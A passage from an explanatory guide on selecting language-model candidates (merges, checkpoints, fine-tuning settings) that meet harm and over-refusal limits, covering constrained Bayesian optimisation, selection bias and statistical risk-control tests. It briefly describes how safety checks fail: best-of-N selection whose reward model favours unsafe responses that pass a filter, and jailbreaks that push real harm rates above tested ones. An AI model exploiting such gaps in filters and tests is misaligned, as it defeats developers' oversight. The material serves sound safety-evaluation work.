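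A 69% chance of being feasible justifies testing a candidate but not releasing it. Gelbart and colleagues therefore define the solution as the candidate with the best expected score among those that meet each limit with at least the probability the user sets. If the developer requires 95% and the standard deviation is still 0.02, the predicted harm rate must be 1.7% or lower to satisfy the 5% limit. With a separate 95% requirement for over-refusal, the chance that both limits hold could be as low as 90%. These probabilities also depend on the surrogate being right, so the final candidate needs its own statistical test.

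### Learning from infeasible candidates

A failed candidate still improves the surrogates. Gardner and colleagues show this with an artificial problem in which very few settings are feasible. None of 30 settings drawn uniformly at random was feasible, while their method used its early failures to locate the feasible settings. A failed candidate's harm rate is much more informative than a bare "fail" because it shows how far the candidate missed the limit, and comparing the rates of several failures shows in which direction the rate falls.

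They also tuned a technique for fast approximate search in large datasets, requiring its error to be no higher than the exact method's. Each search had 100 evaluations. On all eight datasets, the constrained method found faster settings on average than random sampling did. Its speed-up ranged from almost double that of random sampling (18.6 times against 9.7) to only slightly higher (1.64 against 1.56, with a standard deviation of 0.7 between runs). On six of the datasets, it also tested a larger share of settings that exceeded the error limit, because the fastest settings were close to that limit.

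A search for safe and helpful models will probably do the same, since the most helpful feasible candidate is often close to the harm limit. The failed candidates use computing time, but users never see them. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) addresses a harder problem, in which every setting tested must be feasible and the search must start from a setting known to be feasible. A developer would face that problem only if she compared candidates on real users, as in an A/B test.

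### Noisy scores

In the table of learning rates, the tested candidate's helpfulness had no uncertainty. If the measurement has a standard error of 0.02, the surrogate's estimate for that candidate becomes 0.702 ± 0.019, which is slightly closer to 0.65 because a high score is partly luck.

Noise also makes the score to beat uncertain. In the worked step, the candidate with a helpfulness of 0.70 may be infeasible. Suppose it has a 69% chance of meeting the harm limit, and the next best candidate, at 0.66, certainly meets it. The score to beat is then 0.70 with 69% probability and 0.66 with 31% probability. Averaging over the two cases raises A's product from 0.017 to 0.025 and B's from 0.004 to 0.005. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) is about this setting. The general remedy is to draw many possible sets of true scores for the tested candidates, find the best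 feasible candidate in each set, and average the expected improvement over all the sets. Gelbart and colleagues use a simpler score to beat, the best predicted score among candidates that meet the limits with the required probability.

### Counts of harmful responses

A Gaussian process fitted directly to harm rates can assign probability to impossible values. If it predicts a harm rate of 1% with a standard deviation of 2%, it gives a 31% chance that the rate is below zero.

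Gelbart and colleagues show how to model a constraint measured by counts, using the example of a company that wants to cut the calories in a cookie while at least 95% of tasters still like it. They apply the Gaussian process to a hidden quantity g that can take any value, then convert g to a rate with the standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ(g). They treat the number of tasters who like the cookie as the number of successes in independent trials at that rate. For a harm rate, a limit of 2% becomes a limit of −2.05 on g. The surrogate also gives larger tests more weight. Ten harmful responses to 500 prompts and one to 50 are both 2%, but the larger test gives a much more precise estimate.

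The conversion can turn some safety cliffs into gradual changes. In the toy model of refusal margins, the compliance rate rose from 0.003% to 50% as the margin fell in equal steps, slowly at first and then steeply. On the scale of g, the five rates become −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, a straight line that a Gaussian process can fit easily. But the change is still hard to detect at the safe end, where a 500-prompt test finds hardly any harmful responses.

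The conversion does not help when the behaviour itself changes faster. For Wang and colleagues' data mixes, a straight line through the first three non-refusal rates predicted about 20%, but the measured rate was 72%. The same calculation on the scale of g predicts 21%.

### Merges with many coefficients

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation struggles with a per-layer merge that has 56 coefficients. One reason is that almost every merge has at least one extreme coefficient. If each coefficient ranges from 0 to 1, the chance that a random merge has at least one within 0.05 of either end is 19% with two coefficients and 99.7% with 56. Most of the space also remains far from any tested merge, and *MF-SCBO* (2026) notes that the acquisition function can then become nearly flat, so it barely distinguishes one merge from another.

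Eriksson and Poloczek (2020), in *Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, or SCBO, restrict the search to a small box of settings called a trust region:

1. Centre the box on the best feasible candidate. If there is none, centre it on the one that breaks the limits by the least.
2. Draw one possible version of each score from the surrogates, and test the candidate in the box that looks best on that draw.
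3. Enlarge the box when tests bring improvements, and shrink it when they stop doing so.
4. Recentre the box on the best candidate and repeat. If the box becomes too small, start again elsewhere.

The second step is a form of Thompson sampling.

SCBO can stall close to a limit, where the best feasible model may be. *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that when the box reaches a curved boundary, the candidates that would improve the objective tend to break a limit, and the feasible ones nearby may bring no improvement. Both results count as failures, so the box shrinks even though better candidates may exist further along the boundary. On a structural design task, SCBO first restarted at about the time its progress levelled off, though the paper does not claim that SCBO can never recover. For tightly constrained problems, *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization*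 (2025) proposes setting the box's position and size from the surrogates' predictions instead of centring it on the best tested candidate.

### Testing less of each candidate

A developer does not have to run every test on every candidate. In the biscuit example, calculating calories costs almost nothing and a taste test is expensive, so Gelbart and colleagues let the user specify the cost of each measurement and take them separately. Suppose a helpfulness test and a harm test cost the same. If the developer tests for harm first and stops when a candidate fails, she will run an average of 1.07 tests on B and 1.69 on A, instead of two on each. The saving is large for a merge, because testing is most of its cost, and small for a candidate that first needs hours of training.

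She can also start with a quicker version of a test, such as one with 50 prompts instead of 1,000. Multi-fidelity methods combine quick and full tests in one surrogate, and *MF-SCBO* adds this to the trust-region search. A quick test helps more when its score closely follows the full one. According to the formula for one tested candidate, a quick test with a correlation of 0.8 reduces the uncertainty about the full score by 40%, while one with a correlation of 0.4 reduces it by only 8%.

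### Searching for the whole Pareto front

Many studies of language models use multi-objective search, which looks for a good set of trade-offs, instead of setting limits. Researchers measure its progress by hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that the candidates match or beat, bounded below by a reference point. With two measures, the hypervolume is an area.

In this invented example, the developer has tested C and D and must choose between E and F. The second column of scores is 100% minus the harm rate.

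| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmful requests handled safely | Area added, reference at 60 and 90% | Area added, reference at 60 and 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (tested) | 70 | 99.0% | | |
| D (tested) | 78 | 94.0% | | |
| E | 88 | 92.0% | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| F | 73 | 98.5% | 13.5 | 1.5 |

With the first reference point, E would be tested next because it adds more area than F, even though E's harm rate is 8%. Under a 2% harm limit, testing E helps only if it improves the surrogates, and F is the candidate she needs. Moving the reference point to the limit fixes this, because infeasible candidates then add no area. But harm rates far below the limit would still add area, whereas the constrained method aims only for higher helpfulness.

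When scores are uncertain, the acquisition function is the expected increase in hypervolume. The version for noisy measurements averages over possible true scores for the tested candidates as well as the new one.

### Evidence from language models

Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison with random search in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, where they call their method MOBO-Merge. They merged versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B that specialised in following instructions, mathematics and, in half of the experiments, code. They used 30% of each benchmark to guide the search and the other 70% to score the merges on the resulting Pareto fronts, and ran every search with ten seeds.

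The table shows how much more hypervolume the guided search achieved than random search on the held-out 70%. Linear merging averages whole models. Before merging, TIES removes small weight changes and settles conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down. The block method gives each quarter of the layers its own coefficients.

| Models merged | Method | Coefficients searched | Gain with Qwen | Gain with Llama |
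|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Linear | 1 | −1% | 2% |
| Two | TIES | 4 | 15% | 50% |
| Two | Blocks | 4 | 9% | 20% |
| Three | Linear | 2 | 2% | 17% |
| Three | TIES | 6 | 27% | 680% |
| Three | Blocks | 8 | 12% | 119% |

The guided search did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and its advantage was generally larger with more coefficients. With a single coefficient, there was almost nothing to gain. The acquisition function seemed to matter less. When Agarwal and colleagues tried a second one on the two-model Qwen merges, neither was consistently better.

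The comparison slightly favoured the guided search, which tested 4 to 18 starting points in addition to its 100 steps, while random search tested 100 merges. The extra tests are unlikely to explain gains of 50% or more, but they could contribute to the smallest gains. Percentage gains in hypervolume also look larger than the score differences behind them. With three measures, if every score's margin over its reference value grows by 10%, the hypervolume rises by 33%.

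Building and testing a merge of three Llama models took about nine minutes on one graphics processor, so 118 merges would take nearly 18 hours. A developer could use random search to test twice as many in about a day and a half, which would be a reasonable alternative to a more complicated method.

*AUTOMERGE* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also searches over merges. For each block of a model, it chooses a merging technique and its settings, starting with 20 samples and continuing for 200 iterations. To save time, it compares the merges by their loss on held-out data and runs the real benchmarks only at the end. The paper compares this method with five merging techniques at fixed settings, but not with random search.

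AutoMerge combined two Llama 2 models, one for code and one for chat, treating each as a single block. The merged model had 105.3% of the original coding ability and 103.6% of the original instruction-following ability. The best fixed merge had 104.7% and 101.1%, so about 31 hours of searching gained 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points. The second gain came entirely from business questions, one of five subjects tested. AutoMerge did much better with image classifiers and driving models, which the fixed settings suited poorly. AutoMerge's reliance on loss would be a problem in a search for safe models, because loss predicts refusals poorly.

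In *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025) come closest to including safety. They tuned retrieval systems, which find relevant passages in a set of documents and give them to a language model to answer from. Each search tried 50 configurations, the first 20 of them evenly spread. Averaged over five seeds, guided search reached a higher hypervolume than random or evenly spread sampling on both a financial and a medical task. Its advantage appeared after the 20th configuration, when the surrogates began to guide the search. The version that allows for noise did better than the one that doesn't.

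In their work, "safety" means a low risk of false statements, measured by whether the documents support the answer. This score usually rose together with helpfulness, so the trade-off between them that makes harm limits difficult was mostly absent. Both scores conflicted with cost and speed. Their reference point marks the minimum acceptable result, with scores of 50 out of 100 for safety and helpfulness, a cost of $2,000 per million queries and a delay of 20 seconds. It stops useless configurations from earning credit, but the chosen system does not have to meet it. The tests were small, with 20 held-out questions for the financial task and 43 for the medical one.

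None of these three studies imposes a hard safety limit on fine-tuned models. Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues measured a safety score, and Barker and colleagues fine-tuned no models. Barker and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tribes and colleagues that tuned the learning rate, dropout rate and LoRA settings of Llama 2 7B for ability alone. In that study, a direct search method did better than a form of Bayesian optimisation. The case for using constrained Bayesian optimisation on safety scores therefore rests on its success with other kinds of limits and with other language model scores.

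### When random search is good enough

Gelbart and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which assumes that each score changes smoothly with the settings. It can fail if the harm rate jumps.

Suppose first that the tested candidates include both sides of several jumps in the score. The software will then estimate a low correlation between neighbouring settings. If the estimated correlation between scores at one learning rate and at double that rate is 0.1 instead of 0.8, the earlier prediction of 0.698 ± 0.030 becomes 0.656 ± 0.050, which is close to what the software would predict without any test results. Every untested setting gets nearly the same rating, so the search is close to random, but more complex and slower.

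The opposite case is worse, because the surrogate's prediction can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low. A smooth surrogate fitted to the Gemma merges at weights of 0.8 and 0.9 would predict a ToxiGen score near 58 at a weight of 1.0, but the measured score was 86.4. If the developer required at least 80, the search could skip the only feasible merge without testing it. Overrating a bad candidate does less damage, because testing it will reveal the error. To guard against skipping good candidates, the developer can pick some at random throughout the search, for example every fifth one.

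A different surrogate may also help. Lu and colleagues use a random forest, which averages many decision trees, because they consider it better suited to large and complicated search spaces. Each tree divides the settings into regions and predicts one value per region, so a forest can represent a sudden step more easily than a smooth curve can. The forest estimates uncertainty from how much its trees disagree, and this estimate may be misleadingly small in a region with no data.

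Random search also has an advantage when a developer can train only a few candidates. A Gaussian process like the one Gelbart and colleagues use needs one estimate per hyperparameter of how quickly the correlation between scores declines as that hyperparameter changes, plus one estimate of the overall size of the variation. With four training hyperparameters and a separate process for each of three scores, that makes 15 estimates. A developer who can train only 20 candidates would have to make these estimates from 60 noisy scores, and could not then train any more candidates. Barker and colleagues used 20 configurations to start their search.

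Random candidates can also train at the same time. If each run takes six hours, 20 machines can finish 20 random candidates in six hours, while a search that waits for each result before choosing the next candidate takes five days. Versions of the search that choose several candidates at once fall in between.

The surrogate is most useful when feasible settings are rare and the harm rate changes gradually enough for the surrogate to predict where they are. If 1% of settings are feasible, 30 random draws have a 26% chance of including one, and 100 draws have a 63% chance. For a sweep of learning rates or a merge with a single coefficient, a grid or random search is probably enough. For a merge with four to eight coefficients and a budget of about 100 tests, the results from MOBO-Merge favour the guided search, though a developer with a harm limit would have to add that constraint herself.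 She would also do well to fit the surrogate to a graded score, such as the average probability of refusal, and use the harm rate only to decide which candidates are feasible.

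## How can a developer show that the chosen model meets the limits?

The chosen model's scores usually overstate its performance, because the scores are noisy and a model is more likely to be chosen when noise improves its scores. Statisticians call this selection bias, and it gets worse as the number of candidates grows.

Suppose every candidate has a true harm rate of 3%, so none meets a 2% limit. The developer tests each on 500 prompts.

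| Candidates tested | Average of the lowest measured rate | Chance that at least one appears to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 11% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 70% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 99.8% |

These figures hold only if the errors are independent. Candidates that answer the same prompts have partly correlated errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of candidates.

### How much of a checkpoint's lead is luck?

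In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this effect on accuracy, not safety. They studied 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points above the worst.

They split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The picked checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it and by 0.05 points on the other half, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Nearly all of the apparent lead came from using the same questions to pick the checkpoint and to measure its lead.

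More validation data improves the choice of checkpoint. In 60 of the mathematics runs, picking checkpoints with about 310 questions instead of 32 raised accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 points (interval 0.10 to 0.56). But the checkpoints picked with 310 questions were only 0.01 points better than the last checkpoint (−0.33 to 0.35). Picking with 32 questions was therefore about 0.3 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint, and the extra questions mostly made up for that loss. Similarly, in twelve new runs on commonsense questions, going from 32 questions to 1,024 added 0.87 points, but the resulting checkpoints were only 0.09 points better than the last one (−0.06 to 0.22).

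Chang and colleagues call the gains over the last checkpoint unresolved, because an interval that includes zero doesn't show that two choices are equally good. The average gain was positive in nine of the 19 mathematics configurations and negative in the other ten. The true differences were probably small compared with the noise. At 70% accuracy, a score from 310 questions has a standard error of 2.6 points, although comparing checkpoints on the same questions reduces the error in the difference between them.

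*TrialJev* chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss for its scoring task. In the mathematics runs, choosing a checkpoint this way gave results 0.70 points worse than keeping the last one.

Safety scores can differ by far more than 3.5 points between checkpoints, so even a small test can reveal a very unsafe one. Defaulting to the last checkpoint is also riskier for safety, because the damage may come late in training. But luck matters just as much for candidates close to a limit.

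A developer can avoid the bias by keeping some prompts out of the search. She commits to one candidate before testing it on these new prompts, where its luck in the search no longer helps. If it fails and she tests the runner-up and then a third candidate on the same prompts, she is selecting again and the bias returns.

### When the most helpful candidate is a mistake

Picking the most helpful candidate that passes can make the problem worse. Suppose 40 candidates have a true harm rate of 1%, and ten more helpful ones have a rate of 3%. In a test with 500 prompts and a 2% limit, nearly all of the 40 pass, and so does about one of the ten on average. Fewer than 3% of the passing candidates are then infeasible. But because the infeasible candidates are more helpful, the developer picks one whenever at least one passes, which happens about 70% of the time.

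*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) describes the same effect in the choice of a single response. Some systems write several responses to a prompt, discard those a safety filter flags, and return the remaining one a reward model scores highest. The paper uses "safety hacking" to mean that the returned response passes the filter but is unsafe.

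In their toy example, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter blocks the other 60%. The reward model's errors are five times as large for the unsafe responses that pass as for the safe ones. With one response to choose from, 2.3% of the responses returned were unsafe. With 8,192 to choose from, 99.96% were unsafe, because the highest score nearly always came from a large error on an unsafe response.

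The effect was smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 responses to each of 714 prompts from safety benchmarks, and filtered them with Llama Guard 3. They then used a second classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, to identify unsafe responses among those returned. With the Beaver reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one response to 13.4% with 256, but with the Skywork reward model it fell to 6.8%.

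The filter and the responses were the same for Beaver and Skywork, so the difference came from the ranking. With 256 responses, all those that passed the filter were unsafe in 1.6% of cases. An unsafe response outranked every safe one in a further 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. The exact rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, which also makes mistakes.

Wachi and colleagues also tested a method that limits how strongly the reward affects the choice. It kept the unsafe share lower with Beaver, but with Skywork the share was 8.7%, higher than with ordinary ranking.

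A developer is most at risk of choosing a harmful model when her helpfulness score rewards the same behaviour that her harm test misses. A statistical correction can help if the test misses that behaviour by chance, but if the judge that scores the test misses it every time, she needs a better judge.

### Learn then Test

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) give a risk-control method that accounts for the number of candidates. They designed it for settings that a developer adjusts after training, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object. It also works for a list of fine-tuned models if the developer fixes the list before testing the models on prompts that played no part in training or the search.

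1. Choose the limit α and an acceptable probability of error δ, such as 5%.
2. For each candidate, start from the hypothesis that its harm rate exceeds α.
3. Test the candidate on n prompts, count the harmful responses k, and calculate a p-value. This is the probability that a model exactly at the limit would give k or fewer harmful responses.
4. Reject the hypothesis, and so pass the candidate, only if its p-value is below a threshold that allows for the number of candidates.
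5. Choose the most helpful candidate that passes. If none passes, release nothing.

For harm labels, which are either yes or no, the p-value comes from the binomial distribution:

p = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts from n.

The simplest threshold is the Bonferroni correction, δ/K for K candidates. Without a correction, 50 independent tests that each have a 1% chance of a false claim have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026, *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*). Bonferroni limits each candidate's chance of a false claim to δ/K, so the chance of at least one is at most δ, even if the tests aren't independent.

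With probability at least 1 − δ, all the candidates that pass are feasible. The developer can therefore pick any of them for any reason, including their helpfulness scores from the same test.

A looser standard, the false discovery rate, limits the expected share of infeasible candidates among those that pass. It lets more candidates through, but it is less suitable for a developer who will release only one model, because the few infeasible candidates that pass may be the most helpful, as in the example with 50 candidates.

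### What seven failures in 500 can show

In the data-mix example, the only feasible model refused seven of 500 harmless prompts, or 1.4%, under a limit of 1.5%. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 1.5% would refuse seven or fewer about 52% of the time, so the p-value is 0.52 and the test provides almost no evidence that the model meets the limit. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate, which is the rate at which the p-value falls to 5%, is about 2.6%. To pass the test at the 5% level, the model could have refused at most two prompts if it were the only candidate, or none with a Bonferroni correction for all fifteen mixes.

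The table shows the effect of the correction with a 2% harm limit, 500 prompts and a δ of 5%. The last column is for a candidate whose true harm rate is 1%, half the limit.

| Candidates tested | p-value needed | Harmful responses allowed | Chance that the 1% candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 44% |
| 15 | 0.0033 | 2 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 1 | 4% |

Among the 50 candidates in the earlier example, the chance that any of the ten infeasible ones passes drops from 70% to about 0.004%. But on average, fewer than two of the 40 feasible ones pass. The test has very low power, which is the ability to pass candidates that really are feasible. Using more prompts raises the power. A developer testing a single candidate on 2,000 prompts can allow 29 harmful responses, and a candidate with a true rate of 1% then passes about 98% of the time.

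The choice of p-value also affects power. A common formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, works for any score between 0 and 1:

p = exp(−2n(α − measured rate)²)

This formula applies when the measured rate is below the limit. If the limit is 2% and a candidate gives no harmful responses in 500, the formula gives a p-value of 0.67 and the candidate fails, whereas the binomial formula gives 0.00004. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper combination of two inequalities, and Farzaneh and Simeone recommend exact binomial calculations for yes-or-no results.

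If the developer also limits over-refusal, she calculates a p-value for each limit and uses the larger one. If a candidate breaks either limit, the p-value for that limit is below 5% at most 5% of the time, so the larger p-value can't be below 5% more often than that. She can therefore keep 95% confidence that the candidate meets both limits without dividing δ between them.

### How many prompts a low limit needs

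The smallest possible test is one in which the candidate gives no harmful responses at all. It needs

n = ln(δ/K) / ln(1 − α)

prompts, rounded up. For one candidate at 95% confidence, this is roughly 3 divided by the limit.

| Harm limit | Prompts for one candidate | Prompts per candidate, correcting for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 342 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 69,000 |

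Correcting for 50 candidates slightly more than doubles the number of prompts needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Lowering the limit has a much larger effect, since a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many prompts.

These are the minimum numbers of prompts, and a good candidate can easily fail a test of that size. A candidate with a true harm rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of giving no harmful responses to 2,995 prompts. A developer who wants good candidates to pass has to use more prompts and allow a few harmful responses, fixing the number allowed in advance.

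### Testing the candidates in order

Bonferroni treats every candidate as equally likely to pass, but a developer who has finished a search knows which ones look safest. In fixed sequence testing, the developer uses this knowledge to order the candidates, starting with the one that looks safest. The developer then tests each in turn at the full 5% level, stops at the first failure, and accepts all the candidates that passed before it.

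Testing the candidates in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure needs no correction for multiple tests, because a false claim is possible only if the first candidate that violates the limits passes its test. If that candidate fails, testing stops and no later candidate can pass. The chance of error is therefore at most 5%, however long the list. The order must come from other data, such as the search results, because ordering the candidates by their final test results would bring back the selection bias.

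The five invented candidates below all meet the over-refusal limit easily. The developer tests them on 500 new harmful prompts with a 2% limit.

| Order | Helpfulness | Harmful responses | p-value | Bonferroni (0.01) | Fixed sequence (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 1 | 0.0005 | passes | passes |
| 2 | 71 | 2 | 0.003 | passes | passes |
| 3 | 74 | 4 | 0.028 | fails | passes |
| 4 | 76 | 6 | 0.128 | fails | fails, and testing stops |
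| 5 | 73 | 3 | 0.0098 | passes | not tested |

Fixed sequence testing lets her release the model with a helpfulness of 74, while the best she could release under Bonferroni has 73. But if the fourth candidate had come second, testing would have stopped after one pass, and she could only have released the model with 68. A bad order reduces the test's power, but the guarantee still holds, even if the harm rate jumps unpredictably from one setting to the next. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points that share the 5%, which limits the damage from one early failure.

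### Pareto Testing

In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) add a way to choose which candidates to test and in what order. They split the data in two. They use the first part to identify the Pareto front and rank its members by p-value, strongest evidence first. They then test the members in that order on the second part.

If the front includes a model that refuses everything, that model's over-refusal p-value is 1, so ranking models by the larger of their harm and over-refusal p-values puts it at the end of the list.

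The researchers tried Pareto Testing on BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they sped up by skipping parts of its computation. From 6,480 configurations, they wanted the one that used the least computation while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit, with a 10% chance of error. With Bonferroni, each configuration would have needed a p-value below about 0.000015. Across five text classification tasks, Pareto Testing found configurations that used less computation than those found by the other methods that offer a guarantee, including fixed sequence testing ordered by p-value alone. That order ignores computation, so it doesn't distinguish between equally accurate configurations.

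They also tried choosing the cheapest configuration that appeared to meet the limit, with no correction. On the task where they report how often each method broke the limit, this method broke it in more than the permitted 10% of repeated trials, while every method with a guarantee stayed below 10%.

### Searching for candidates that will pass

Much of the Pareto front is irrelevant to a developer with a fixed limit, because some candidates will certainly fail and others give up usefulness for more safety than the limit requires. In *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023), Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues use the final test to direct the search.

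The researchers first calculate the highest measured rate that would pass. In their example, the limit is a 5% error rate, the final test has 5,000 examples, and the permitted chance of a mistake is 10%. With Hoeffding's formula, a candidate passes at 3.5% or lower. An exact binomial test would allow about 4.6%, and in practice the researchers use a sharper formula than Hoeffding's. They then search for Pareto-optimal candidates in a band around the passing rate. The band is wider when they have less data for the search, because the measured rates are less certain.

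In the hypervolume example, the developer moved the reference point to the harm limit so that candidates above the limit added nothing to the hypervolume. A search designed for the final test has to target a harm rate below the limit. With a 2% limit and one candidate tested on 2,000 prompts, the candidate passes only if its measured harm rate is at most 1.45%, so a search that targets 2% would mostly find candidates that fail.

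With 50 evaluations, the guided search matched a grid of more than 6,000 configurations. It also did better than ordinary multi-objective searches in almost all comparisons, which covered fairness, robustness to misleading patterns, image generation and faster language models. None of the tasks measured harmful responses. The method relies on finding several good candidates, because a candidate whose true rate equals the passing rate has only about an even chance of passing on new data.

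### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

All of these tests use a number of prompts fixed in advance. Sequential versions replace the p-value with a running score called an e-process, much like the score used earlier to drop bad candidates when it reached 20. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains the idea using roulette, where a player who can make money on average has shown that the wheel isn't fair.

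Here the player bets that the candidate meets its limit. She starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each response by

1 + μ(α − L)

where L is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and μ is the size of the bet. With a 2% limit and a μ of 0.765, a harmless response multiplies her wealth by about 1.015 and a harmful one divides it by four. The stopping rule is the earlier one in reverse: a wealth of 20 passes the candidate, and an infeasible candidate has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching it. For 50 candidates with a Bonferroni correction, she waits for 1,000.

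With this bet, her wealth reaches 20 after 198 harmless responses in a row. On average, it takes about 370 responses if the candidate's true harm rate is 0.5%, and about 2,550 if the rate is 1%. Raising μ almost to its maximum of 1.02 shortens the minimum run to 149, the same as the fixed test with no failures, but she then loses nearly all of her wealth after a single harmful response.

Farzaneh and Simeone describe a full version, adaptive Learn then Test, which Zecchin and colleagues introduced in 2024. In each round it can test the candidates with the most wealth, and it stops once enough have passed. Unlike successive halving, it keeps its guarantee even though earlier results determine which candidates it tests and when it stops. Farzaneh and Simeone say that it needs substantially fewer evaluations than ordinary Learn then Test, though their worked example is about scheduling traffic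 in wireless networks.

### What the guarantee does not cover

Farzaneh and Simeone stress that a candidate that passes may not be the best one, can still fail on individual requests, and may do worse under some conditions than others. The 95% applies to the procedure over repeated use, not to any single model, so a developer who makes 20 releases at this level should be prepared for one of them to break its limit.

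The guarantee assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 1% of ordinary harmful requests and 20% of those using a certain jailbreak. If 2% of the harmful test prompts use the jailbreak, the model's harm rate is about 1.4% and it can pass a 2% limit. If the jailbreak later spreads to 30% of harmful requests, the rate rises to 6.7% with no change to the model.

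The guarantee also does not cover people who adapt their prompts to get past refusals. A developer worried about them needs separate tests in which people or programs actively search for failures.

The calculation also treats the judge's labels as correct, so the developer must first adjust the limit for the judge's errors, as Feng and colleagues do. Farzaneh and Simeone also describe a sequential form of prediction-powered inference, published by Park and colleagues in 2025, that relies more on the judge when its labels prove accurate.

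The guarantee also covers only the average harm rate. In a test with 44 equally large categories of harm, a model that complied with 88% of requests in one category and none in the others would have an overall harm rate of 2%. A separate limit for each category would catch this, and the developer could again use the largest p-value. However, testing a 2% limit would take at least 149 prompts per category, or 6,556 in total. Grouped prompts also weaken the overall test. With ten prompts per category and the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, 500 prompts provide about as much information as 180 unrelated ones.

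The guarantee applies to one round of testing. If no candidate passes and the developer trains new ones to fix the failures she saw, she needs fresh prompts for the second round, because results on the old prompts influenced the new models. The chance of error also adds up across rounds. If she expects to need two, she can set δ to 2.5% in each to keep the total at or below 5%.

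## Does enforcing the limits during training make selection unnecessary?

A developer whose candidates keep failing the final test may prefer to enforce the limits during training. If training kept the harm rate below 2%, the first finished model would be feasible, and she would not need to choose among candidates.

### A price that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method, the standard way to do this, turns the limit into a price:

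maximise helpfulness − λ × (harm − α)

As before, α is the harm limit and λ is the price of one percentage point of harm. But λ, now known as the multiplier, changes during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (harm − α))

where η is a step size. The price rises while the model breaks the limit and falls once the model meets it. Suppose λ is 2, η is 0.5, the limit is 2% and the current harm rate is 4%. The new price is 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 3.

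The table applies this rule to candidates A to D from the first invented example, keeping the weight on over-refusal at 1. In each round, the candidate with the highest score under the current penalty determines the next penalty.

| Round | Price of harm | Best candidate | Its harm rate | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | B | 4.0% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | B | 4.0% | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | D | 0.5% | 3.25 |
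| 4 | 3.25 | A | 1.5% | 3.00 |

Round 5 repeats round 2, so the penalty on harm cycles through the same values and the procedure keeps returning to B. The harm rate averages exactly 2% over one cycle, although B exceeds the limit every time. Training changes the weights gradually, which usually makes the swings smaller, but the last checkpoint can still be above or below the limit.

Like a weighted sum, this method can't select some models at any value of λ. One is the second of the three earlier models, which have harm rates of 0%, 2% and 4% and helpfulness scores of 60, 66 and 80. An augmented Lagrangian solves this by adding a penalty on the square of the excess harm. If λ is zero and the penalty is four times the squared excess, the third model, which is 2 percentage points over the limit, loses 16 points and scores 64. The second model then has the highest score, 66.

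### From Safe RLHF to SafeDPO

Dai, Pan and colleagues applied the multiplier to chat models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). People compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

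That takes three training jobs, and the chat model has to write new responses throughout the last one. Later methods replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of response pairs and makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

C-DPO, from *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), ranks the responses in each pair by reward minus the Lagrange multiplier times the cost, runs DPO, then updates the multiplier. SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other, so it needs no separate reward or cost model. *SafeDPO* (2025) needs only one stage. It swaps the labels when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, drops pairs in which both are unsafe, and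 uses an offset, Δ, to push safe and unsafe responses further apart.

| Method | Reward and cost models | Reinforcement learning | Price of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | yes | yes | adjusts during training |
| C-DPO | yes | no | adjusts between rounds |
| SACPO | no | no | the developer fixes it |
| SafeDPO | no | no | none, but the developer sets Δ |

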